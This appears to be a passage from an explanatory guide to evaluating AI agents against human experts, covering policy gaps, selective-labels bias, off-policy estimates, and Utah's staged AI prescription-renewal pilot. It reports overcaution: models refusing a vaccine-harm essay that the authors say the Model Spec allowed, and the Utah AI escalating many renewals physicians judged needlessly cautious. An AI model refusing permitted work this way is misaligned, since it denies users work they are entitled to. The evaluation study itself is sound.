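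OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes an early way of using disagreements to improve rules. Experts wrote a moderation policy and labelled a small set of examples. GPT-4 labelled the same examples without seeing the experts' labels. The experts then studied the mismatches, asked the model for its reasons, clarified the policy and repeated the process until they were satisfied. OpenAI said this cut the work from months to hours, but it published no figures on how many mismatches the policy caused or whether the new wording worked better on new examples.

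*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models disagree when applying 56 written rules, adapted from the principles that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023. Five open models judged whether the responses in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. However, many of these rules are far vaguer than a returns policy, such as one that requires a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

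In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested whether such splits point to faults in the rules. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models express in ordinary use, and had models write requests that force a choice between the two values in a pair. In one request, a user wants a paragraph telling the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. Twelve leading models from four companies answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and the researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores. Over 70,000 of the more than 300,000 requests produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

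The researchers then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Three models from different companies judged each answer by majority vote, and a verdict of "ambiguous" counted as a failure. All five answers failed in 9.7% of the scenarios with high disagreement and in 0.7% of those with low disagreement. If the rules are sound, varied answers should make it more likely that at least one complies, so when all five fail, the rules themselves may be at fault. In one example, helping the user broke a safety rule, and refusing broke the instruction to assume good intentions.

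This result supports using splits to decide which clauses to read first, but not to settle a single case. At least one of the five answers passed in about 90% of the high-disagreement scenarios. The judges were also inconsistent, with a kappa of 0.42. When one judge's objection was enough to fail an answer, all five answers failed in 49.4% of those scenarios. Some of the judges' disagreements were about unclear rules. For instance, they disagreed about whether a home-school science curriculum breaks a rule about factual accuracy if it leaves out evolution but everything it includes is correct.

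Models can also agree on an answer that the policy doesn't support. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues consider this a breach of the Model Spec, which allowed users to request arguments from any point on the spectrum of opinion, though others may read the rules differently. Models from one company share much of their training, so their agreement is poor evidence that a rule is clear.

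Borkakoty and colleagues ran four models on 400 return requests, all ambiguous by design. All four models chose the same outcome in only 4.2% of cases. But when the researchers repeated some of the requests, two runs of the same model matched only 29% to 70% of the time, depending on the model. A shop should therefore run each model several times on a case, and on some cases where the policy is clear, before treating a split between models as a sign that the policy is unclear.

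Dong and colleagues compared models with people directly. Each participant applied two of 20 university speech policies to 20 real controversies, and 30 people judged each policy. The researchers also had a model play raters with different backgrounds. The human and simulated raters ranked the policies by ambiguity in a similar order, but the correlation was only 0.48. Asking a model outright how ambiguous each policy was worked worse. On policies written to sound clearer or vaguer than they were, these direct ratings almost reversed the true order. Simulated raters are therefore good enough to draw up a list of suspect clauses, but clerks should check it.

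### Unclear procedures at Amazon

In *Mind the Goal*, Piskala, Chen and colleagues (2025) traced disagreements between people and models to unclear operating procedures. They evaluated a chatbot that answers Amazon employees' questions about matters such as leave and expenses. Three models labelled each conversation, marking where the employee moved on to a new request, whether each answer succeeded and, if it failed, why. Human experts used the same written procedures and agreed with the models' labels in about 75% of cases. The experts and models disagreed about where requests began or whether answers succeeded in 13% of conversations, and about the cause of a failure in 17%.

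The researchers blame ambiguous definitions in the procedures and expect to bring the disagreements below 5%. This is plausible, but they don't report sorting the disagreements by cause. Their list of failure codes also appears in two versions. In the definitions, code E1 means that the chatbot misunderstood the employee, while in the models' instructions it means that the chatbot retrieved irrelevant documents. If the people and the models worked from different lists, some of their disagreements about causes weren't real.

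Their method of finding unclear definitions also can't catch them in yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer succeeded. A conversation goes to human experts, who can then refine the definitions, only if all three models give different labels. With only two possible labels, at least two models must agree. A team with a panel of models should also send two-to-one splits to a person, along with a sample of unanimous verdicts.

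### Repairing the policy and scoring again

Repairing a gap takes five steps:

1. The policy's owner rules on the general question, such as whether the 30 days run from the order or from delivery, without knowing which answer the agent gave.
2. The owner adds the ruling to the policy, with an example and the date from which it applies.
3. The agent reruns every case that the clause affects, including those on which it had agreed with the clerk.
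4. Adjudicators score the new proposals against the ruling, because some of the clerks' old decisions no longer fit the policy.
5. Clerks and the agent apply the new text to fresh cases, since wording that settles the old ones may fail on others.

The original disagreements should keep the label "policy gap", because neither side broke a rule that did not yet exist.

Suppose the agent and the clerks agreed on 900 of 1,000 cases, and the 30-day clause affected 20 of the disagreements and 60 of the agreements. With the new text, the agent follows the ruling in 17 of the 20 and 56 of the 60, so the agreement rate rises from 90% to 91.3%. If the shop had rerun only the 20 disagreements, it would have reported 91.7% and missed the four new mistakes among the 60. The error is small here, but it always overstates the agreement rate, as in the FDA's example of rechecking only the disagreements.

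Changing the policy works better than correcting the answer to each case. The maintainers of τ-bench, working independently of Cao, revised all seven airline tasks that the audit found were affected by gaps in the policy, but they changed the customers' instructions or the answer key, not the policy. As a result, two tasks that depend on the same clause now have opposite answers. The passenger may upgrade her ticket and then change the flight in one task but not in the other, and a single sentence in the policy would have settled both.

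The owner can sometimes leave a rule as it is and add guidance on how to read it, as courts do when they follow principles of interpretation. He and colleagues gave their five models 12 such instructions, including to read a rule narrowly or to read it broadly. On the five rules they tested, the models disagreed the most, or nearly the most, when they had no guidance. But the best instruction varied by rule, so a shop can't assume that a single instruction, such as "read every rule narrowly", will help with all of its rules.

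Clarifying a policy may improve an agent only slightly. When Borkakoty and colleagues gave their agents a definite rule for each ambiguity, the average score for following the policy rose by 0.26 on a five-point scale.

### Rewriting the policy to fit the agent

The easiest way to remove a disagreement is to change the policy until the agent's answer counts as correct. OpenAI's loop risked this because the experts saw the model's answers and reasons before they edited the policy.

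He and colleagues had a model rewrite five rules to reduce disagreement between different ways of reading them, and their results show how a rule can lose some of its meaning in the process. On 5,000 new conversations, the disagreement almost disappeared. But one of the original rules required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, while the new version only forbids promoting or condoning them. A response that ignores cruelty would satisfy the new version and arguably break the old one, though most people who compared the two saw no substantial change in meaning. Measured disagreement over this rule fell by about 90%, but the rule probably became easier to apply partly because it now requires less. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent judgements may still depart from what the rule's author intended.

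At the refund desk, counting the 30 days from the order date would be easier for the agent, because every record contains that date, whereas finding the delivery date means searching the courier's system. But a customer whose parcel took two weeks to arrive would lose almost half of her time to return it. The owner should therefore write down the reason for each ruling and estimate who loses by it. If nearly every ruling adopts the agent's reading even though the owner ruled blind, the questions may have been leading, and someone outside the project should review them.

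Some clauses should also stay open to interpretation. He et al. and Dong et al. both point out that flexible wording lets a rule adapt to situations its writers did not foresee. If the owner wants clerks to use their judgement about worn headphones, the policy can say so, and adjudicators can treat later disagreements about them as possible legitimate alternatives.

### Treating staff habit as policy

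The opposite mistake is to copy whatever the staff do into the policy. Suppose every clerk refuses refunds for faulty goods that arrive without the original box, although the policy doesn't mention boxes. The agent grants these refunds and cites the rule on faulty items. The three tests give the same result as for the late Christmas presents, since the clerks agree with each other, the models' decisions match the agent's, and only the agent can cite a clause. Agreement figures therefore can't show whether a staff practice is sensible or a bad habit.

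The owner has to decide by asking how the practice began, what it is for and whether the shop would publish it. The owner would probably accept extra time for Christmas presents, because it helps customers who could not have returned them sooner. The owner would probably reject the box rule, because it denies refunds to people who meet every written condition. If the owner rejects a practice, each decision based on it is an expert error, however many clerks followed the practice. The shop should then contact the customers it wrongly turned away.

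Some good reasons, such as a dispute with a supplier, can't go into the policy because they are temporary or confidential. The shop can then have the agent escalate the affected cases without telling it why.

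## Can later outcomes show who was right?

An adjudicator's verdict is an opinion, so an organisation may want to check it against what happened afterwards. For many disagreements it can't, because only the clerk's decision took effect and nobody saw what the agent's choice would have led to.

Even when the outcome of a single case is known, it is weak evidence of whether the decision was right. A clerk who sends a refund to a new bank account without checking whose it is has made a bad decision, even if the account turns out to be the customer's. As *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) explains, an outcome usually depends partly on events the decision-maker can't control. Averaging over many cases evens out this kind of luck but doesn't remove the bias from missing outcomes.

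### Selective labels

Bail is the standard example. A judge who releases a defendant before trial soon learns whether he returns to court. If she detains him, nobody can learn whether releasing him would have been safe, so a model that would have released him can't be proved right or wrong. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty. A "label" here is a recorded outcome, and the labels are selective because earlier human decisions determined which ones exist.

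Outcomes are often missing for only one kind of disagreement. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes a small-loans company that he advised. When a loan officer approved an application that the model would have refused, the company could see from the repayment record who was right. When the officer refused one that the model would have approved, there was no loan and so no repayment record. The company therefore couldn't test whether the model's extra approvals were sound, although it was considering the model partly as a way to lend to more people.

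Filling the gap with the outcomes of similar cases can mislead, because the expert may have used information that the model lacks. Suppose 100 defendants have identical criminal records. The judge releases the 60 who came to court with their families, and 6 of them (10%) later fail to return. She detains the other 40, of whom 12 would have failed to return. A model that uses only the records would release all 100. The failure rate estimated from the defendants the judge released would be 10%, but the true rate would be 18%.

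In medicine, a decision can also seem to confirm the judgement behind it. If doctors withdraw life support after a cardiac arrest because they expect no recovery, the patient's death doesn't show that they were right. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies this kind of prognosis and collects experts' estimates of how patients would have fared if life support had continued. Those estimates are useful, but they are another form of adjudication.

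### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Lakkaraju and colleagues found a partial way around the problem, which they call contraction. It relies on some judges releasing more people than others. Suppose a court assigns 1,000 defendants at random to each of two judges:

| Who decides | Released | Failed to return |
|---|---|---|
| The lenient judge | 900 | 108 |
| The strict judge | 800 | 88 |
| The lenient judge, then the model | 800 | 68 |

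For the last row, the model ranks the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by risk and "detains" the 100 riskiest. The judge had released all 100, so their outcomes are known, and 40 failed to return. The model therefore matches the strict judge's release rate with 20 fewer failures, without any guesses about what detained defendants would have done.

The comparison assumes that the two judges receive similar defendants, which random assignment ensures on average, and that a defendant's behaviour after release doesn't depend on which judge released him. The judges must also differ enough in leniency, and the lenient one must have handled enough cases. Even then, the method can't test the release of anyone the lenient judge detained. The 68 failures reflect the combined decisions of the judge and the model, because the judge had already detained 100 people, perhaps for reasons missing from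 the model's data.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, applied this idea to bail in New York City. They grouped judges by leniency and compared those who sat in the same courts at similar times, when the assignment of defendants was close to random. The additional people whom stricter judges detained included many low-risk defendants, not only the riskiest, so the model could get a better result from the same number of detentions. In one simulation, using the model cut failures to appear in court, which the main analysis called "crime", by up to 24.7% without detaining more people. That simulation rests on stronger assumptions than contraction does, because it also released some defendants whom judges had detained, and the researchers had to estimate those outcomes.

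A later study by the economist Ashesh Rambachan, which Courthouse News reported in *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, analysed 758,027 New York bail decisions. It found that the decisions of at least 32% of the judges were inconsistent with maximising expected utility, meaning they did not fit any consistent weighing of the risks. This is evidence of mistakes in a judge's overall pattern of decisions, but it doesn't show which ones were wrong.

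A refund desk could try contraction if it assigns requests at random and one clerk approves 95% while another approves 85%. The agent would filter the lenient clerk's approvals, and the desk would count how many false claims the agent still approved. This works only for a choice like approving or refusing, where approval reveals whether the claim was false. It doesn't help with choosing between a refund and a repair, because each reveals only its own result.

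### Weighting the cases where agent and clerk agreed

Another method uses the cases in which the clerk happened to do what the agent would have done. The outcomes of those cases are also the outcomes of the agent's choices. However, the matching cases are not typical, because they over-represent situations in which staff usually choose as the agent does. The inverse-propensity estimate corrects for this:

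estimate = (1/*n*) × the sum, over matching cases, of (outcome / *p*)

Here *n* is the total number of cases, including those that don't match, and *p*, the "propensity", is the probability that staff make that choice in that kind of case. If staff make a choice one time in five, each example of it counts five times.

Suppose the shop handles 100 cheap and 100 expensive faulty items. The policy allows either a refund or a repair, and the shop wants to know how many customers order again within six months. The agent would repair every item.

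| Item | Clerks' choice | Cases | Customers who order again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Refund | 80 | 48 |
| Cheap | Repair | 20 | 10 |
| Expensive | Refund | 20 | 14 |
| Expensive | Repair | 80 | 64 |

Under the clerks' decisions, 136 of 200 customers (68%) come back. Among the 100 cases where the clerk chose a repair, 74 come back, so the agent's policy looks better at 74%. But four fifths of those repairs were of expensive items, whose owners return more often. The weighted estimate is:

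(10 / 0.2 + 64 / 0.8) / 200 = (50 + 80) / 200 = 65%

The agent's policy is therefore slightly worse than the clerks', assuming that clerks choose repairs for reasons unrelated to whether the customer will return. If they offer repairs mainly to patient, loyal customers, even 65% is too high. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, state the two conditions for an exact answer in a related problem. Among cases with the same recorded facts, whether an outcome is visible must be unrelated to what it would be, and every kind of case must have some chance of a visible outcome. If nothing is known about how the cases were selected, the data give only a range of possible answers.

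The second condition, called overlap, fails when staff always treat one kind of case the same way. Suppose the clerks had refunded all 100 cheap items. The formula would then have no cheap repairs to weight and would give 80 / 200 = 40%, as if every customer with a repaired cheap item would leave. Averaging only over the matching cases would give 80%, the figure for expensive items alone. The true value could be anywhere from 40% to 90%.

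Nearly uniform treatment is almost as bad as uniform treatment. If the clerks had repaired only one of 100 cheap items, that case would have a weight of 100. The estimate would be 90% if that customer came back and 40% if she didn't.

The shop can detect this danger from the weights before it sees any outcomes. The effective sample size, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), is 64 in the original example and about 4 in this one. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation* (2026) found that accuracy depended on how much the past decisions disagreed with the new policy. Effective sample size helped identify which sets of records were risky to use, but not which of several new policies to trust within one set.

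Adding a model that predicts outcomes can help. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) lists this "doubly robust" approach among the standard ones. The model predicts the result of the agent's choice in every case, and the weighted matches correct the prediction. Cheap repairs have no matches, so their estimate would be pure prediction. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) finds that existing estimators "fail drastically" when the past decision-maker always made the same choice in the same kind of case. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) treats entirely new actions as harder still. At the refund desk, for example, the agent might offer half the price back and let the customer keep the kettle, which no clerk has ever done.

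Consistent clerks provide a high expert baseline, but the more consistent they are, the less we can learn from their records about any other choice. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, suggest using the experts' decision in place of the missing outcome when the experts all treat a type of case the same way. This is reasonable if their consistency comes from expertise, but if it comes from a shared bad habit, such as refusing refunds for goods without their original box, the agent loses marks for correctly proposing a refund.

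### Why long tasks are harder

For a sequence of actions, the probabilities multiply. If staff would take each of the agent's ten steps half the time, they would take all ten in only one case in 1,024, so a matching case would have a weight of 1,024. A further problem with agents based on language models is that they can write almost any text as their next action, so the past decision-maker had practically no chance of producing most of what a new agent would do (Gonuguntla, 2026, *The Replay Gap*).

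Gonuguntla also tested the shortcut of borrowing an outcome from another model's run. Software agents worked on real programming problems, and a second model took over partway through. An evaluator predicted each result from how the second model had done on the whole task alone. It predicted failure for all three switches that succeeded and success for two that failed. It was right about most of the other switches, but only because nearly every run failed. Five cases from small models are weak evidence, though such errors are unsurprising because the second model inherited work that it would not have done itself. Researchers can check programming tasks directly by restoring the files and letting the second model continue, but a shop can't restore a customer's situation to what it was before a refund.

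*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) handles long conversations by evaluating each turn separately, and it does not claim an unbiased estimate for whole conversations. A refund desk can do something similar by weighting only the final decision, which has a few possible values, and ignoring the steps that led to it.

### A randomised trial of risk scores

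*Does AI help humans make better decisions* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) used a randomised trial to avoid assumptions about why judges decide as they do. The trial took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides at a first hearing whether an arrested person must deposit cash bail or can sign a bond without paying. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk tool based on age and criminal history, scores the risk of missing court, of a new crime and of a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The software calculated a recommendation for every case, but the judge saw it in only a randomly chosen half.

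The half in which the judge did not see the recommendation was in effect a shadow test, while the other half tested the recommendation as advice to the judge. With both halves, researchers can compare the judge alone, the judge with the PSA, and the PSA alone.

The researchers count two kinds of error. One is a signature bond for someone who is then arrested for a new crime, which the records show. The other is cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it, which they don't. Random assignment makes it possible to measure the change in the hidden error anyway. Suppose each half has 1,000 cases:

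| | Signature bonds | New arrest | No new arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 700 | 140 | 560 |
| Judge with the PSA | 730 | 150 | 580 |

Both halves should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble with a signature bond. If the judge gives bonds to 20 more of them in the half with the PSA, she must be imposing unnecessary bail on 20 fewer. The PSA therefore adds 10 errors of the first kind and removes 20 of the second, which leaves 10 fewer errors per 1,000 cases. Nobody knows how many unnecessary bail decisions there were in either half, but this calculation requires only the difference between them.

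The PSA alone never decided a case, so its error rate can only be bounded. The same reasoning applies to an ordinary shadow test. Suppose clerks handle 1,000 refund requests, and the shop eventually learns whether each approved claim was false. The agent would refuse 50 claims that the clerks approved, and 30 of these prove to be false, so the agent makes 10 fewer errors than the clerks on those 50. The agent would also approve 60 claims that the clerks refused, but the shop doesn't learn whether those were false. If all 60 were honest, the agent makes 60 fewer errors on them, and if all were false, it makes 60 more. Overall, the agent makes somewhere between 70 fewer and 50 more errors than the clerks.

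The width of that range is 120 errors, twice the 60 hidden cases. More generally, D'Amour shows that for a test with a single group of decisions, the width is (1 + *ℓ*) times the share of cases that the human refused and the AI would have accepted, where *ℓ* is the weight of a wrongful refusal relative to a wrongful approval. More agreements narrow the range only if they reduce that share. Ben-Michael and colleagues could narrow it further by combining the two halves of their trial, because the judge's decisions in each half revealed different outcomes.

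The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the trial. The judge went against the PSA's recommendation in just over 30% of cases. She agreed with it about 5.6 percentage points more often when she saw it, but seeing it did not significantly improve her decisions.

The PSA alone was harsher than the judge and would have imposed substantially more unnecessary bail, while the difference in bonds followed by a new arrest was generally not significant. The bounds were informative partly because the PSA was harsher, since the outcome can be observed when the judge is the more lenient of the two. The judge alone was clearly better overall if an unnecessary bail decision is at least 1.78 times as bad as a bond followed by a new arrest. Below that ratio the data were inconclusive, and the PSA was not shown to be better at any ratio from 0.01 to 100.

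The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model, and asked it to decide. It too would have imposed more unnecessary bail than the judge. This shows that the method can evaluate a system nobody has used in court, but it is weak evidence of what today's systems would do, because Llama 3 is far behind current models.

These results don't contradict the ones from New York. Kleinberg and colleagues compared a model with judges at the same release rate, which tests how well the model ranks defendants by risk. The PSA's recommendation also depended on its own threshold for bail. If that threshold was too low, the recommendations would look harsh even if the ranking was sound. The Dane County results are also interim and come from only one county.

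The trial's definition of a correct decision is also limited because it covers only what would happen after a signature bond, as Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who would commit a new crime on a signature bond might also pay cash bail and commit the same crime, in which case bail would have prevented nothing. Finding out would require knowing both outcomes for the same person. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that data can't reveal both without further assumptions, for example that detention never makes anyone more likely to offend.

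### What organisations can do

The simplest approach is to use outcomes that don't depend on the decision. If the shop tests every returned item in its workshop, it learns whether the kettle was faulty regardless of what the clerk and the agent decided. It must test every item, because testing only those the clerks found suspicious would reintroduce selection bias. These tests can show that the agent misjudged a fact, but not whether a refund or a repair was the better response.

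An organisation can also look for mistakes that the agent and the clerk share by following up the cases on which they agreed. If 12 of 900 claims that both approved later prove false, the agent would have paid those 12 as well. But agreed cases are usually easier, so their failure rate shouldn't be applied to the rest. As in any other review, adjudicators who look at the 12 should not know the outcome.

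The shop can learn about the disagreements themselves by randomising. If a repair is a legitimate alternative to a refund for this kind of case, a coin flip can decide which one the customer gets. The agent's proposal still has no effect on the outcome. Each option has a known probability of one half, so the clerk's private reasons and habits can't bias the comparison. The shop can then estimate the result of any policy for choosing between the two, including the agent's.

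If the shop prefers refunds, it can use a biased coin that picks them 80% of the time, but each repair then has a weight of 5 and the estimate becomes less precise. With an even split, the shop would need about 390 refunds and 390 repairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60% of customers ordering again. Detecting a five-point difference would take about four times as many.

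Randomising is defensible only when both choices are acceptable, and in medicine it would normally also require ethical review and patients' consent. A shop should not choose at random whether to pay a stranger or whether to ignore a report of a dangerous fault. When the agent and the expert disagree about decisions like these, the organisation has to rely on adjudicators, and it should not use even a limited live release to find out what would happen.

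## How much evidence is enough to extend an agent's authority?

After the shop has sorted its disagreements, it has to decide which actions the agent may take without a clerk's approval. A single pass mark, such as 95% overall agreement, is unreliable because the rate depends on the mix of cases. An agent that matches the clerks on 97% of routine requests and 80% of disputes scores 95.3% when disputes make up 10% of the queue and 90.2% when they make up 40%. The same agent could pass in a quiet month and fail after Christmas if the share of disputes rises.

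The overall rate also counts every mismatch equally, so the shop needs a separate limit on severe agent errors and enough cases to show that the agent stays below it.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent handles 300 cases without a severe error. If its true rate of severe errors is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so 1% is the 95% upper limit. An agent with a higher rate would have made at least one severe error in more than 95% of such tests. For *n* clean cases:

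upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

| Cases without a severe error | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |

Even with a limit of 1%, a shop that makes 10,000 refunds a month could still be sending 100 of them to the wrong people. A single severe error among the 300 cases raises the limit to about 1.6%, and the shop would then need about 475 cases in total, with no further error, to bring it back to 1%.

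The formula also assumes that each case is a separate test and that adjudicators notice every error. If 100 of the 300 requests concern the same faulty kettle, those 100 amount to little more than one test. If adjudicators catch only half the errors, a clean record over 300 cases supports an error rate limit of 2%. They need to check agreements as well as disagreements.

A team that keeps changing the agent and retesting it may eventually get a passing result by luck. An agent with a true error rate of 1% has a 5% chance of a clean record over 300 cases. If the team tests ten such versions, each on new cases, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. The team can guard against this by testing the winning version once more on fresh cases.

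At 1,000 cases a month, collecting 30,000 would take two and a half years, and the shop would probably have replaced the model by then. Making the error impossible is often better. If the payment software only allows refunds to the card used for the purchase, the agent can't send a refund to anyone else's card.

If there is no such barrier, the shop can deliberately collect difficult cases. Suppose one request in 100 contains a trap, such as two customers with the same name. If the agent handles 300 trap cases without a severe error, the upper limit on its severe error rate for traps is 1%, which amounts to 1 in 10,000 requests over the whole queue. This works only if the collected traps resemble the real ones and the agent makes almost no severe errors on other requests.

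### Deciding by type of action

An agent's authority can be extended in levels. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) survey agents that help run computer networks and cloud services in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*. They define each level of autonomy by the tools an agent may use to read, the tools it may use to make changes, and the checks it can't bypass. For each level they propose a contract that also covers the evidence required, limits on execution, how to introduce and reverse changes, and what to record. They found fairly strong evidence for agents that look things up and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence for agents that change settings, where a mistake does more damage.

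A refund desk can apply the same idea to each type of action. Suppose the shop has run 2,000 cases in shadow mode and set two conditions before seeing the results. The upper limit for the severe error rate must be at most 0.5%, and the agent's agreement with the clerk must be no more than three percentage points below the expert baseline, after allowing for sampling error. The shop groups the cases by the agent's proposed action, since that action would have taken effect.

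| Agent's proposal | Cases | Agreement with clerk | Expert baseline | Severe errors | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund up to €20 to the original card | 900 | 97% | 95% | 0 | 0.3% |
| Book a repair | 600 | 95% | 94% | 0 | 0.5% |
| Refund over €20 to the original card | 300 | 93% | 92% | 1 | 1.6% |
| Refuse a refund | 160 | 81% | 90% | 0 | 1.9% |
| Refund to a different account | 40 | 95% | 93% | 0 | 7.2% |

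The overall agreement rate is 94.5%, so a pass mark of 95% would have kept the agent from making small refunds, which it does well. A pass mark of 94% would have let it refuse refunds, even though it agrees with the clerk on refusals much less often than a colleague does.

Small refunds meet both conditions, and repairs barely do. If second clerks have decided 200 of the repair cases, the agent's one-point lead over the baseline has a margin of error of about 3.7 points, so the agent could be as much as 2.7 points below it. Larger refunds fail because of the severe error, and the shop can move them to review mode while it finds the cause. A clerk should keep control of refunds to a different account, because even with a high agreement rate, 40 cases are far too few for the action most useful to a thief.

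The ceiling can be above zero, because clerks make severe errors too. But if they pay the wrong person once in 5,000 refunds, the shop would need about 15,000 clean cases to show that the agent is no worse. So the shop usually has to set the ceiling by the loss it can bear. At 3,000 small refunds a month, an upper limit of 0.33% means up to ten wrong payments of at most €20 each, or €200 a month.

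### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is trying to extend an AI system's authority in stages. The system, built by Doctronic, renews prescriptions, which the law reserves for licensed professionals, but a state programme for testing AI let officials waive the rules for the company. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the procedure. The parties signed it in October 2025, although it is still titled a draft. Patients prove their identity, photograph their medicine's label and answer questions about side effects, other medicines and changes in their health. The software checks a pharmacy database for a newer prescription, then either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the request to a physician. It can't start a new medicine or change a treatment plan, and the list of about 190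 drugs it can renew excludes controlled substances.

When Doctronic applied, its main evidence was its own study of 500 remote urgent-care visits. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of visits, and its treatment plan was consistent with the clinician's in 99.2%. Experts who reviewed the mismatched diagnoses judged the AI's better in 36.1% of them. According to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), company scientists wrote the study and nobody had reviewed it independently.

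The study also tested a different task from renewing prescriptions. An AI system that can diagnose a sore throat may still miss that a patient's kidneys have deteriorated since her last prescription. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch. A shadow test at an ordinary clinic could have provided that data.

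The agreement instead starts with review mode:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* and HLTH (2026) both describe phase 2 as a check of 10% of cases, but the signed agreement requires physicians to review every decision. The state later told its medical board that clinicians would review prescriptions soon after issue. For 1,000 prescriptions, reviewing all of them and finding no severe errors would put the upper limit on the severe error rate at 0.3%, while reviewing 10% with the same result would put it at 3%. Under either account, the AI acts on its own authority in phase 2, because the prescription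 reaches the pharmacy before a physician checks it.

The state has since tightened the conditions for leaving phase 1. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, little more than one for each drug on the list. Now each group of medicines needs 250 of its own, and the office must still approve the move. This is a clear improvement, though even 250 prescriptions without a severe error leave an upper limit of 1.2% on the group's severe error rate.

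The agreement names the measures for each phase, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks. Utah is stricter with newer pilots in which an AI system also diagnoses, such as one for mild acne. At first, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. To advance, the system must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time across hundreds of cases. It must also miss no "hard stops" in those cases, meaning ones it must block or escalate, so dangerous errors are judged separately from ordinary disagreements.

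### The first five months

The state published results for the first five months in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and physicians judged 31% of those escalations overly cautious. For every 1,000 requests, these rates give:

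| | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 |
| AI escalated | 193 | 87 |

An overall agreement rate of 85% would count the 87 needless escalations, which would have wasted time, the same as the 65 renewals, which might have continued a medicine that was no longer safe.

When a physician did not approve a recommended renewal, a second physician reviewed the case. The state also reported that at least one physician found the renewal appropriate in 97% of all cases. Rechecking only the disagreements cannot lower an agreement rate, so this figure could not have been below the original 91%.

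Out of 100 recommended renewals, the first physicians questioned nine, and the second physicians shared the doubt in about three. If the second physicians had reviewed all 100 and been equally strict, they would also have questioned about nine, including six that the first physicians had approved. Roughly 97 renewals would then pass if one physician's approval were enough, and 85 if both had to approve.

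On the same assumptions, two physicians would agree on 88 of the 100 cases, while a physician and the AI would agree on 91. That fits the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides, which report that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. The slides give no figures, so it isn't clear how the state measured agreement between clinicians. If it used only the disputed cases that went to a second physician, the human baseline would be misleadingly low.

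The 91% is an acceptance rate from review mode, so the AI's recommendation may have influenced the physicians, who also worked for Doctronic. They judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If it failed to ask about a recent hospital stay, the physician might approve the recommended renewal without knowing about the stay. To find such omissions, independent physicians would have to interview a sample of patients themselves, without seeing the AI's notes or recommendation.

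Doctronic also sent the state an analysis that rated the disagreements on a published scale of medical risk. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the pilot, records ratings of no risk, minor risk and minor-to-moderate risk. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. These results are encouraging, but physicians had checked every renewal before it took effect, so the absence of incidents is weak evidence of how safe the AI would be alone.

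### The medical board's objections

In a letter of 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. They had learned of it only after it went live. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because the physician has to check for side effects, new drug interactions and signs that the medicine no longer works. Patients whose prescriptions continue without these checks could spend months or years on unsuitable treatment.

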